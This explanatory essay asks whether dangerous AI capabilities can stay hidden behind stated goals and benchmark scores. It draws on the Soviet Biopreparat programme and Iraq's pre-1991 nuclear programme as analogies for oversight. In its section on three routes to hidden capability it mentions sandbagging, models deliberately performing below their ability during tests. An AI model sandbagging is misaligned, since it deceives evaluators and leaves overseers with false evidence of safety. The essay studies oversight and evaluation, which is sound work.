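# Can dangerous AI capability build up unseen inside harmless-looking research?

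## Stated goals, headline scores and hidden capability

Governments, funders and the public seldom see inside a research programme. They follow it through its announcements, its published results and, where they can find out, the money and equipment it uses. This works well enough for most research, but less well for research that could also supply the means of serious harm. A programme may produce those means while pursuing something else, and its published results may not show it.

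Weapons inspectors in the twentieth century had to ask whether a dangerous ability could grow inside a programme whose stated purpose was harmless and whose published numbers showed only modest progress. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies and regulators now face a harder version of this question, because one AI model can serve many purposes and its makers learn what it can do largely by trying it out.

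An overseer, such as an inspectorate, a regulator or a funding body, can usually see three things about a programme. The *stated goal* is what the programme says it is for, in its charter, funding application, declaration or publicity. The *headline metric* is the score or indicator outsiders use to follow its progress. The *resources* are the staff, money, materials and, for AI, computing power that go into it. The overseer needs to know what the system can do, but all three are only loosely related to that. The goal describes an intention, the metric measures what its designers chose to measure, and the resources roughly limit what the programme could achieve but don't show what it did achieve.

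### Dangerous capability

A *dangerous capability* is an ability that brings some actor materially closer to causing a specified serious harm. A claim about such a capability is hard to test unless it states which harm, which actor and how much closer. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 introduction from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes the core idea as weakening a constraint on a credible path to harm.

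A burglar owns a van, knows which houses are empty in August and has a buyer for stolen goods, but cannot open a good lock. For this burglar, a machine that cuts a working key from a photograph is a dangerous capability because it removes the constraint. A faster van may be more impressive engineering, but it isn't a dangerous capability here because the burglar still couldn't open the lock. The key machine adds almost nothing for a trained locksmith, who could already open the door.

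CSIS uses an analogy to describe the general case. The harm lies beyond a gate, and an actor climbs towards it on a ladder whose rungs are money, materials, expertise, access and staff. The gate's height represents only how difficult the harm is to cause, so a harm behind a low gate may still be catastrophic. A state laboratory starts with most of the rungs in place, while a lone amateur has few. An AI model can add rungs, so the same model may matter a great deal to one actor and hardly at all to another.

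*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) applies this point to test design. In its running example, the threat comes from software developers inside an organisation. The paper leaves general programming skill off the list of critical abilities because these people can already program. Tests should instead measure whether the model makes them better at carrying out cyberattacks.

Any such judgement needs a baseline. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets its danger thresholds relative to existing tools. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at almost all mental work. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for deciding which AI abilities to watch, requires an identifiable causal path to severe harm. It also requires the outcome to be new in some respect, meaning that the actor in question could not bring it about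 at the same scale or for the same cost without advanced AI. The framework gives the tools available in 2021 as an example of a baseline.

The threshold for "serious" harm also varies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, includes risks of a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. The same ability in the same model can therefore count as dangerous under one document but not the other.

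Capability here means the potential to cause harm. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing language models, distinguishes this from realised harm, which also depends on the user's intent, the setting and any filter on the model's output. A capability can therefore be dangerous even when restricted access prevents any harm.

Many such abilities are *dual-use*, meaning they can be used for both good and harm. OpenAI describes every ability it tracks this way: skill in cybersecurity helps people protect vulnerable systems or attack them, and skill in biology helps them develop cures or weapons. An overseer may therefore learn little from a stated goal, even a sincere one. The researchers may want only a cure, but the knowledge they produce can also be used to develop weapons.

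### How a language model is made

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in response. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build one, starting with a neural network, which is a large web of simple calculating units. Each connection between units has an adjustable strength, called a weight, and a modern model has billions or trillions of weights.

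In *pretraining*, developers train the network on a huge amount of text and other material, much of it from the internet. A language model is typically trained to predict the next word. When a prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely next time. This process takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task.

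*Fine-tuning* trains this model further on a smaller set of examples, such as medical questions with good answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes its own attempts, and the training procedure strengthens whatever led to the rewarded ones. The reward may reflect which answers people prefer, or it may come from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. An automatic check rewards the result without specifying which skills the model learns to reach it. Developers then often connect the finished model to tools such as a web browser, a memory or a code editor, through additional software called scaffolding.

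Pretraining text covers chemistry, law, cookery and computer code, and predicting the next word well in each subject takes some grasp of it. The result is a single set of weights that a hospital, a software firm and a criminal can all use. Users and developers set the purpose later, through instructions or fine-tuning examples. A model has no separate chemistry component that an inspector could recognise, as they could recognise the production line in a missile factory. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how an input leads to an output, because the network spreads information across very many units.

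They also describe *emergent capabilities*, which arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full information about the training set-up. If that is right, an overseer would still have to test the model to learn what it can do, even if the developer disclosed every detail of its method.

A *by-product capability* is an unintended ability that arises from work towards another goal. The term is broader than "emergent" because it includes abilities that people could have foreseen if they had considered the question.

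### What scores and spending show

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for marking them, that developers use to compare models. The headline metric of an AI project is usually a benchmark score. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) calls such a score "a noisy aggregate" over dissimilar samples, and instead defines capability as a stable pattern of performance across tasks that share a structure.

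Simple arithmetic brings out why the difference matters. Suppose a benchmark mixes several kinds of task. Its score is then a weighted average,

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ,

where sᵢ is the model's success rate on one kind of task and wᵢ is that kind's share of the questions. If success on a single kind rises by some amount, the headline score rises by that amount multiplied by the share. Let two questions in every hundred call for finding security flaws in software. A model that goes from failing all of these to solving all of them gains two points overall, which an outsider would read as routine progress. Where no question calls for the skill, its share is zero and the score does not move at all.

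Scores also lose information on a *saturated benchmark*, where leading models score so near the maximum that the test can no longer distinguish them or measure further gains in ability. It is also common for scores to overstate ability. Bengio and colleagues point out that models can reach correct multiple-choice answers by shortcuts, that training data sometimes contain the test questions, and that models that do well on tests often prove less useful in practice. A score alone therefore can't prove that a model has or lacks a dangerous ability.

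A model's test results depend heavily on how hard the testers try to draw out its abilities. *Elicitation* is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, by prompting, tools, more computing time or further training. Thorough elicitation, as OpenAI describes it, uses the most capable system settings, the best scaffolding available and a version of the model that almost never refuses a request on safety grounds. If the company intends to release the weights, its testers should also consider fine-tuning the model, since anyone who downloads it could do the same. Results also depend on *test-time compute*, the amount of computation a model may spend on a task while someone uses or tests it, because many models solve harder problems when they can work for longer.

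The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a test shows and what the same model can do when better elicited. Because of this gap, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a developer's own capability test as a lower bound, which an outsider with better tools, more computing power or different hunches about the model's strengths may exceed. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that test AI, argues that a claim about capability is "really just a claim about a testing configuration" if it does not disclose how the testers elicited that capability.

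Developers accept much of this. Both of OpenAI's frameworks call a one-time elicitation a lower bound, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that other actors may put significantly more effort into eliciting abilities than Google puts into assessing risk.

Computing power can at least be measured, and some AI laws use the amount used in training to decide which models need closer oversight. But Bengio and colleagues note that developers can now improve a model by letting it compute for longer in use, which a threshold on training doesn't count. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation, which passes on much of the large model's skill at a fraction of the cost.

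Scores and size are still useful for deciding when a model needs a full assessment. When Google updates a model it has already assessed, it uses the model's size and general benchmark results, among other things, to decide whether to assess the new version fully. It may also run quick versions of its danger tests. This is sensible to the extent that dangerous skills rise along with general ones. General benchmarks could miss a sharp gain in one narrow skill, so the quick danger tests would have to catch it.

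### Three routes to hidden capability

A *hidden capability* is an ability that a system has but that its assessor does not know how to bring out. An ability may be hidden from a regulator but known to the system's engineers, or it may be hidden from everyone.

One route is concealment, in which people inside the programme know about the ability but keep it out of the declaration, the publications or both. What they do declare may still be accurate. Concealment takes effort and accomplices, so it tends to leave traces, such as unexplained purchases, rooms that visitors may not enter and staff who might one day talk. Secrecy can also have a commercial motive. AI companies withhold much about their training data and internal tests to protect trade secrets, and outsiders see equally little whatever the reason.

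An ability can also arise as a by-product that nobody looked for. The declaration is then honest and complete as far as anyone inside knows. Searching the files for evidence of concealment turns up nothing, and interviewing staff helps little because they cannot disclose what they have not noticed. The ability comes to light when somebody asks the system a new question or a user finds it by accident.

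The remaining route is a weak test. Assessors test for the right ability but get a low result because they prompted the model clumsily, gave it too little time or withheld tools that a determined user would have. Models can also perform below their ability when tested, a behaviour known as *sandbagging*. Of the three routes, this one may mislead an overseer most, because it produces a document that looks like evidence of safety. OpenAI has responded by treating some models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule that out. This shifts the burden of proof, but it also means applying safeguards to models that may not have needed them.

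The routes can overlap. A by-product becomes a case of concealment if staff discover it and keep quiet, and a company that would rather not find a dangerous ability has little reason to pay for a strong test. But the remedies differ. Uncovering concealment takes access and people willing to speak, finding by-products takes wider questions, and fixing weak tests takes more effort and skill in elicitation. An overseer who misjudges the route may spend heavily on the wrong remedy.

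### Four questions for each case

If overseers can explain any low score as poor elicitation and any clean inspection as good concealment, no evidence can count against their suspicion that something is hidden, and they can justify any degree of alarm. The safeguard is to ask what independent evidence eventually settled each case, and to accept that it sometimes showed there was nothing to find.

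Four questions keep the comparison honest across eight cases, two from the history of weapons inspection and six from AI:

1. What was declared? This covers the stated goal and whatever the programme told outsiders about its work.
2. What was measured? The answer may be a benchmark score, an inspector's reading or nothing at all.
3. What was there? This is the actual ability, as far as later evidence establishes it, including the possibility that there was none.
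4. What exposed it? The source may be a defector, a better test, an accident or a researcher who tried something new.

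## The Soviet biological weapons programme inside a civilian agency, 1974 to 1992

The Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a biotechnology agency, in April 1974. Its stated civilian goal was to develop and make medicines, vaccines and other biological products, but it also housed much of the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972. Western governments had no credible inside account of Biopreparat until one of its institute directors defected in 1989.

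The Soviet Union concealed this programme, and the record of it is still incomplete. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, notes that the Russian government keeps the programme's documents secret. Most of what historians know comes from former Biopreparat scientists, whose clearances were too low for them to follow decisions at the top. Declassified American intelligence reports and Kremlin papers kept by Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party official, fill some of the gaps.

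### One secret decree and one civilian decree

The Soviet army had worked on biological weapons since 1928. By the late 1960s this work was stagnating, and Soviet biology had fallen well behind the West. According to Zilinskas, the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov saw a chance to catch up and advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that genetic engineering could produce better weapons. Former colleagues thought he cared little about weapons and wanted the funding and influence. Zilinskas repeats a remark, possibly apocryphal, in which Ovchinnikov complained that the party would never pay for ten new drugs but would give full support to anyone who offered one weapon.

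A top-secret decree in 1971 gave priority to biotechnology for military use and ordered the creation of Biopreparat. A second decree, in 1974, launched a programme to apply biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. This civilian programme was real, so someone who knew only about the 1974 decree would have had an accurate account of Soviet biotechnology that omitted the weapons work.

Estimates of the programme's size vary widely. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, counts 52 Biopreparat sites and at least 50,000 staff, with perhaps 15,000 more people in Ministry of Defence laboratories. The Federation of American Scientists, a Washington research group, gives 25,000 to 32,000 people, with about 10,000 more in military laboratories. Part of the gap may come from what each source counts, since Davis's 52 sites include workshops and garages.

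The system also included dual-use factories. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, counts at least seven or eight "mobilization" plants, which could switch to making weapons on a huge scale if the government expected a major war. In peacetime such a plant could make ordinary civilian goods, so its production figures would not have revealed its capacity to make weapons.

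### Cover stories for outsiders and staff

Biopreparat gave different explanations of its work to different people. Slides from CISSM (2013), a security research centre at the University of Maryland, summarise the findings of the main scholarly history of the programme, a 2012 book by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. Officials told local residents and other outsiders that an institute did civilian research, a cover story they called the "open legend". Many of the staff were given a "closed legend", that the institute secretly worked on defences against biological attack. Only people with a special clearance officially learned that the work was for offensive weapons. At Vector, the large virus institute in Siberia, 30 of 4,200 employees held that clearance.

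The number of clearances shows how many people the authorities told, but others may have guessed. The CISSM slides also quote Igor Domaradskij, a senior Biopreparat scientist, who thought only a complete novice could have missed what the work was for. Still, an outside investigator interviewing employees at random would mostly have met people who could describe civilian or defensive work and at least half believe what they were saying.

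The KGB, the Soviet security service, had two departments in every institute and occasionally briefed staff on foreign threats. Its officers told scientists that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to keep up. Biopreparat scientists later claimed that nobody had told them about the treaty. When it came into force, the party newspaper *Pravda* reported this but did not print the treaty's article containing the ban.

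The cover was credible largely because some of the civilian work was real. By the late 1980s Biopreparat controlled much of the country's production of vaccines, antibiotics and other essential medicines. *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* credits it with laying the foundation for Russia's largest drug maker. Davis estimates that civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any site, and the CISSM slides give the same figure, but the Federation of American Scientists describes a staff split more or less evenly between weapons and cures. Either way, outsiders could see only the medicines, so a headline metric based on Biopreparat's civilian output, though accurate, would have revealed nothing about its main business.

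### A treaty that depended on purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It bans countries from developing, producing, stockpiling or acquiring biological weapons. Britain's original draft would also have banned research and allowed inspectors to visit suspect sites. Leitenberg reports that American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. The Soviet Union ratified the treaty in 1975 and announced that it had no biological weapons.

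The treaty allows countries to keep some dangerous germs, because a total ban would have closed medical laboratories all over the world. It prohibits holding germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that protective or other peaceful purposes cannot justify, a test repeated in a United Nations document on verification. A laboratory testing a new vaccine and one developing a weapon both need live germs, animals and a safe way to infect them. They differ in how much material they hold and what they intend to do with it.

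An inspector on site might have been able to judge the quantity, but the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect. Nuclear inspectors had a right to measure the material a country declared. Anyone who accused the Soviet Union of making biological weapons had to infer its leaders' intentions from scattered clues, and Soviet officials could always offer a medical explanation. A country that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

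The Soviet side had the same difficulty in judging the United States, which had given up its offensive programme in 1969. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former American weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centres. Zilinskas recounts that Petrovsky complained of a superficial visit and seemed unimpressed. Seeing empty laboratories could not prove to him that the programme had ended. The FBI and the US Army had made matters worse by using a double agent, until mid-1971, to feed Moscow the false story that the programme was continuing in secret. Leitenberg doubts that this deception influenced the Soviet decision to cheat, and adds that Soviet intelligence never found the supposed programme.

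### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax, a bacterial disease mainly of livestock, killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals where foreigners could not travel freely. The city had a military base, Compound 19, that American analysts already suspected of housing a biological weapons laboratory. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, trace the affair through declassified American files. The first reports appeared in October 1979 in a newspaper close to Russian émigrés in Frankfurt. They gave few details and put the number of deaths in the thousands.

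In its first assessment that month, the CIA considered a weapons accident one possibility but had too little evidence to settle the matter. Analysts then went back to satellite images and intercepted communications from the spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and of a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister. American agencies had held this evidence for months without knowing to look for it.

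The Soviet government said people had eaten meat from infected animals. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to review the evidence, and he was not persuaded that there had been an accident. He had some good reasons. Anthrax was common among animals in the region, and vets had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones, as expected if the meat was to blame. A Russian-speaking American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual.

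The timing also seemed wrong for an accident. People kept dying for nearly two months, whereas specialists believed that inhaled anthrax spores caused illness within days. American analysts explained this by supposing that a cloud of spores had killed the first victims and contaminated meat had killed the later ones. But Meselson saw no evidence in the intelligence reports of intestinal anthrax, the form that people catch from meat. The lack of evidence might also have counted against the Soviet story, but he took it as a reason to distrust the reports, most of which came second-hand from Soviet doctors.

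Meselson had another reason to be wary of the intelligence agencies. They were also accusing Soviet allies of attacking people in Southeast Asia with a toxin called "yellow rain", and later investigations, some involving him, did not substantiate the charge. In 1988 Soviet doctors toured American cities with autopsy data from Sverdlovsk. Meselson called their explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax, and the following year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

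Meselson changed his mind through fieldwork in Sverdlovsk, where he led a team in June 1992 and August 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Tissue that local pathologists had preserved from the victims showed the chest damage typical of inhaled anthrax. The team also asked relatives where each victim had been during the day in early April 1979. The victims' homes formed no clear pattern on a map, but nearly all their daytime locations lay in a narrow strip running south-east from Compound 19, in line with the wind records. Rediscovered studies from the 1950s had shown that inhaled spores could take weeks to cause illness, so one release could explain all the deaths.

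Meselson published these findings in *Science* in 1994. He and the American government now agreed on where the spores had come from but not on how many had escaped. Meselson estimated a gram at most, while American analysts argued that it was pounds. The difference was crucial under the treaty because a defensive laboratory might have a legitimate use for a tiny amount but not for a large one. So a map that located the source almost to the building could not settle whether the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. Wampler and Blanton report that later information from people involved in the programme pointed to a production plant, where maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter.

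The intelligence agencies were right about the cause, but they had also accepted an explanation involving meat that was not needed to account for the evidence. Meselson was wrong about the cause for years, though his reasons were defensible. He could not test the Soviet account because the Soviet government kept investigators out of the city. Compound 19 belonged to the Ministry of Defence, so even correctly identifying the cause of the outbreak would not have revealed what Biopreparat was doing.

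### Pasechnik's defection

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran Biopreparat's institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described a network that was using genetic engineering to develop new weapons. (Zilinskas dates the defection to March, but most accounts say October.) David Kelly, a British microbiologist who later visited the sites, writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that Britain and the United States already had an impressive collection of intelligence by the mid-1980s, but that only Pasechnik's account was credible enough to get the attention of senior politicians.

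Western governments caused some of the delay. Davis recalls that after 1969 they closed intelligence desks and moved or retired the people who understood biological weapons. In 1979, the year of the Sverdlovsk outbreak, a senior British official called the threat "nebulous". Davis blames a habit of judging weapons by the size of their explosion, which he calls nuclear blindness.

*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses Kremlin papers to describe a dispute among Soviet officials in January 1990. The Foreign Ministry proposed sharing a little information about Sverdlovsk with the Americans. The defence minister objected that this would contradict everything the Soviet Union had said before, and the Foreign Ministry backed down the next day. On 14 May the British and American ambassadors delivered a formal protest. The next day Lev Zaikov, who oversaw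 the arms industry, sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a highly selective account of the programme. Hoffman concludes that officials lied to each other as well as to the world.

Historians differ in emphasis on Gorbachev's role. Hoffman finds it unclear before Zaikov's letter. Leitenberg says the papers prove that Gorbachev knew about the illegal programme and repeatedly denied it to Western leaders, but adds that military officials habitually lied to him too. Questioning the country's political leaders was therefore of limited use to outsiders. In August 1990, for example, the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart that the Soviet Union had no biological weapons.

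### What the visitors found

Gorbachev agreed to let British and American experts visit Biopreparat. The two sides negotiated for months over which sites the visitors could enter and what they could record. Kelly writes that this gave the Soviet authorities time to clean up and prepare cover stories. In January 1991 the team visited four institutes, which it had chosen because Pasechnik knew them well.

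At Obolensk, south of Moscow, officials closed off the plague laboratories and some test chambers, supposedly because of quarantine rules. At Vector, technical staff admitted working on smallpox, but senior officials contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts said the test chambers were for agricultural projects and the milling machines were for grinding salt. The visitors left more suspicious, but with no single decisive piece of evidence. According to Kelly, every site they saw in Russia could have served peaceful as well as military purposes.

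Such evidence can easily mislead. In December 1991 a Soviet team made a return visit to American sites and saw derelict bunkers and weapons-filling lines left over from before 1969. The team claimed that the United States was keeping its programme in reserve. Both teams had seen equipment that could be used for weapons and had concluded what their governments expected. The British and Americans were right, but they had Pasechnik's testimony to check the buildings against.

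Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet programme had existed and ordered an end to it. That September the three governments signed an agreement on further visits, and inspectors went to four Russian sites in 1993 and 1994. This time they looked for equipment or capacity that did not fit a site's stated purpose. They found large production areas in buildings hardened against attack, safety measures far stricter than the current work required, and space for weapons-filling lines. Such a mismatch is stronger evidence than dual-use equipment alone, because a civilian explanation must also account for the excess.

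Russia never opened its military laboratories, and Kelly thought Biopreparat had been only a peripheral part of the programme, providing it with expertise and respectability. Return visits to the American drug company Pfizer alarmed the industry, which wanted to protect its trade secrets. Kelly believed this helped turn the United States against a draft agreement on inspections under the treaty. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, and the treaty still has no inspectorate.

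### Alibek's testimony and its limits

Kanatjan Alibekov, who later took the name Ken Alibek, defected to the United States in autumn 1992. As a former deputy director of Biopreparat, he could describe the whole organisation, whereas Pasechnik had known mainly his own institute and its partners. He had also been on the Soviet side during the 1991 visits and confirmed that Soviet officials had deceived the visitors. Yeltsin had already admitted to the programme by then, so Alibek mainly added detail about its scale and structure.

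Some of Alibek's claims have not held up. He described intercontinental missiles that could carry biological weapons to the United States, and Davis also reports that such missiles were available before 1985. Leitenberg found no evidence for them. The CISSM slides add that the claim did not appear in Alibek's original debriefings, that American intelligence does not believe it, and that work on one such missile began in the 1970s but stalled. Without the missiles, the weapons' likely targets were in Europe and China. The slides also reject as spurious the story in Alibek's memoir that the Soviet army used a biological weapon at Stalingrad in 1942.

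Despite these disputes, other evidence supports the existence of a large illegal programme, including Pasechnik's account, the Kremlin papers, Yeltsin's admission and what the inspectors saw. But the disputes do suggest assessing each of an insider's claims separately. Alibek was much better placed to know how Biopreparat had prepared for the visits than what had happened at Stalingrad before he was born.

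### Evidence from outside and inside

Western governments could see roadblocks, a suspicious military base and an outbreak that the official story explained badly. They could also estimate the programme's size. In a public report in 1986, the US Defense Intelligence Agency argued that the programme was far too big for any reasonable peaceful or protective purpose, which was the test set by the treaty. The argument was correct, but it relied on intelligence that outsiders could not check, and the Soviet government denied it.

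The purpose of Biopreparat's research was much harder to see. Its buildings looked like those of a civilian industry, and many of its workers had heard only a cover story. An insider had to identify which institutes mattered and which explanations were false. Inspectors could then test the insider's claims, which made them more credible than testimony alone. Oversight that relies on insiders therefore depends on someone being willing to take the risk of speaking out, a problem that proposals to protect whistleblowers at AI companies also try to address. Pasechnik came forward fifteen years after Biopreparat began. No comparable witness has emerged from the three main military laboratories, which remain closed to foreign inspectors, and historians still do not know what work went on there after 1992.

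## Iraq's nuclear programme: what inspectors missed before 1991 and the false alarm of 2003

Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear research centre twice a year without detecting the country's nuclear weapons programme, which had several thousand staff by early 1991. In 2003 an American-led coalition invaded Iraq, partly because American officials wrongly believed that Iraq had revived the programme. Iraq is a better test than Biopreparat of what inspectors can learn once they are inside, because Biopreparat never faced regular inspection.

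### What inspectors checked at Tuwaitha

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, promising not to build nuclear weapons and agreeing to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check its civilian nuclear work. The agency calls these checks *safeguards*.

Under its safeguards agreement, Iraq had to declare all its nuclear material and the facilities that handled it. Inspectors measured the declared material and compared the result with the records. If a store held 100 fuel rods in April and nobody had reported using any, they expected to count 100 in November. A lower count would suggest that Iraq had diverted some to a weapon. This is a sound way to catch the diversion of declared material, but it can't detect material that Iraq never declared.

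The research centre stood at Tuwaitha, south of Baghdad. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) lists what the agency inspected there: two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store, which together occupied little more than a quarter of the site. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of conversations published by PNNL, an American national laboratory, former inspectors recall hundreds of buildings behind a bank of earth more than 30 metres high. Iraq had raised the bank after Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor there in 1981. It was a reasonable defence against another raid, but it also kept inspectors from seeing the rest of the site.

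The Israeli attack pushed Iraq towards a more secret route to a bomb. In January 1982 Iraq's Atomic Energy Commission, which ran Tuwaitha, set up an office to study enrichment, the process that makes uranium usable in a weapon. Richard Hooper, a former inspector, says every part of the weapons programme began at Tuwaitha. Work later spread to other sites, including a large enrichment plant at Tarmiya. In 1989 the government named the programme Petrochemical Project 3.

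Inspectors could not fully monitor even the buildings they entered. Jacques Baute, who later led the agency's Iraq team, points out that they visited in April and November. Between visits, Iraq could use the same rooms for something else.

Iraq also had undeclared uranium. It bought hundreds of tonnes abroad between 1979 and 1982 but reported only some of the purchases, according to *Nuclear* (2004), a report by the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for Iraq's weapons after the 2003 invasion. More uranium came from a fertiliser plant at Al Qaim, which extracted it from phosphate ore. Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer who served as a deputy leader of the IAEA's Iraq team, writes in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) that American intelligence knew about Al Qaim but the IAEA did not.

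The agency had the power to demand a "special inspection" of an undeclared site, but it was reluctant to do so because this amounted to accusing a government of cheating. Baute says the system was built on the assumption that countries that signed the treaty would comply with it. He rejects the charge that the agency alone had failed, because its member states shared this assumption and had designed the rules around it. Some of those states also knew Iraq was buying parts for centrifuges, the spinning machines used in one method of enrichment. They could have told the agency, which could also have read about some of the purchases in the press.

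Better reading would still have uncovered only part of the programme. Iraq's other main enrichment method used huge magnets, which Iraq built almost entirely by itself. Baute believes hardly anyone outside the core group of Iraqi scientists knew about this work.

### What gave the programme away in 1991

Iraq's defeat gave inspectors powers that no treaty had offered. They could go anywhere, question anyone and demand any document. In April 1991 the UN Security Council required Iraq to declare everything it had that could contribute to nuclear weapons. Iraq first denied having any material usable in weapons. At the end of the month it submitted a longer list, which included 23 buildings at Tuwaitha but left out the enrichment plants and the weapons laboratory, according to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, a digest of the agency's reports by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

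The first inspection team arrived in May. Thorne, who led a later one, says bombing had wrecked every important building at Tuwaitha. Iraqi staff helped the team find the declared reactor fuel, which they had moved to pits in farmland during the air raids. Elsewhere on the site, the inspectors found stripped rooms and signs of burned records. Some buildings seemed to have been damaged further after the bombing, and someone had scattered debris from elsewhere to hide traces of earlier work.

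Iraqi officials said the plant at Tarmiya had made electrical transformers. The inspectors noticed that the site had needed an enormous supply of electricity and had long rows of identical distribution cabinets, neither of which fitted a transformer factory. They took photographs but did not yet know what the plant was for.

Veterans of the American wartime bomb project, who had seen such a plant before, studied the photographs in Vienna and identified it. One of them sorted the pictures into two piles and explained that the larger halls were for a first stage of enrichment and the smaller ones for a second. At about the same time, aerial photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs, which were magnets, near Tuwaitha just after the first team had left. Specialists had tended to dismiss the magnet method of enrichment as obsolete because the United States had abandoned it in the 1940s.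 Thorne objects that modern computers and magnets had changed what the method could do, at least for a government that did not mind the cost.

The second team chased the magnets from one military camp to another. Guards at one camp refused to let the team in, so two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back gate. Two colleagues drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles, many with their loads uncovered. Iraqi personnel fired warning shots. On 7 July, under threat of tougher sanctions, Iraq admitted to three methods of enrichment and to nearly 400 tonnes of uranium it had never reported.

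The July declaration also mentioned experiments with plutonium, the other main material for a bomb. Iraqi scientists had irradiated uranium in one of the two reactors that inspectors visited, then separated the plutonium in a laboratory at Tuwaitha. The IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991), the record of a board meeting that September, gives the amount as three grams, while later accounts give five or six. Iraq called the quantity insignificant, and it was far too little for a weapon. Germany's representative replied that the agency might well have exempted such an amount if Iraq had reported it. The board was worried that inspectors could count everything on Iraq's list and still not know how a listed reactor was being used.

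At the same meeting Iraq's representative dismissed talk of an explosive device as a figment of the imagination. He pointed out, correctly, that the inspectors had reported no evidence of one. Less than two weeks later, a source inside Iraq revealed where officials were temporarily keeping documents, and the inspectors got the information while the papers were still there. Iraqi officials seized the first batch the inspectors found and returned it about six hours later without the files on weapon design. The next day the inspectors raided a second building and refused to give up what they found, so Iraqi forces held them in the car park for four days. They left with a progress report describing work on the components of a bomb.

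Iraq still hid the scale of its centrifuge research, claiming it had been a small project at Tuwaitha. The real centre was in a Baghdad suburb that coalition bombers had neither found nor attacked. This became known in August 1995, after Hussein Kamel, the president's son-in-law and head of the weapons programme, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over a large collection of documents. Although inspectors had almost unlimited rights, it took them four years to learn the full extent of the centrifuge work, and they did so only after Kamel defected.

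### From correct declarations to complete ones

A declaration is *correct* if everything on it is accurate and *complete* if it leaves nothing out. Before 1991 the agency concentrated on correctness, which it could establish by measuring what was on the list. Completeness is harder to check because inspectors have to look for something without knowing what or where it is. Similarly, an AI company's report is correct but incomplete if it gives accurate test results without mentioning the tests the company never ran.

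Reform began in late 1991, when Hans Blix, the agency's director general, asked an expanded group of advisers how to improve safeguards. The agency's board endorsed a work programme in December 1993, and Hooper managed it. He called it Programme 93+2 because it was supposed to finish within two years, in time for a conference on the treaty.

South Africa and North Korea also influenced the work. South Africa revealed in 1993 that it had built nuclear weapons and taken them apart. It invited inspectors to check and granted every request to visit a site. In 1992 North Korea let inspectors wipe surfaces in a laboratory, apparently without realising how much the dust could reveal, and the results did not match the plutonium it had declared. The agency demanded a special inspection, citing satellite images of a waste site that had been covered with earth and trees. North Korea did not comply,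 and the agency could not force its way in to find out more.

The reforms widened what inspectors could use in four main ways:

- **Declarations.** Material accounts had told the agency little about a country's equipment, purchases or research, so it sought more information about all three. In Iraq, inspectors had recorded the serial numbers of machines and asked the manufacturers what else they had sold. If a company had supplied five machines and the inspectors had seen one, they asked Iraq for the other four.
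- **Access.** Inspectors gained rights to visit more places, including parts of a nuclear site where the state had declared no nuclear material. At Tuwaitha this would have covered most of the buildings.
- **Environmental sampling.** A cloth wiped across a surface can pick up microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium, which a laboratory can then analyse.
- **Outside information.** The agency began to compare declarations with satellite images, published sources and intelligence from governments. Hooper notes that in Iraq much of this intelligence came because the agency had asked for it.

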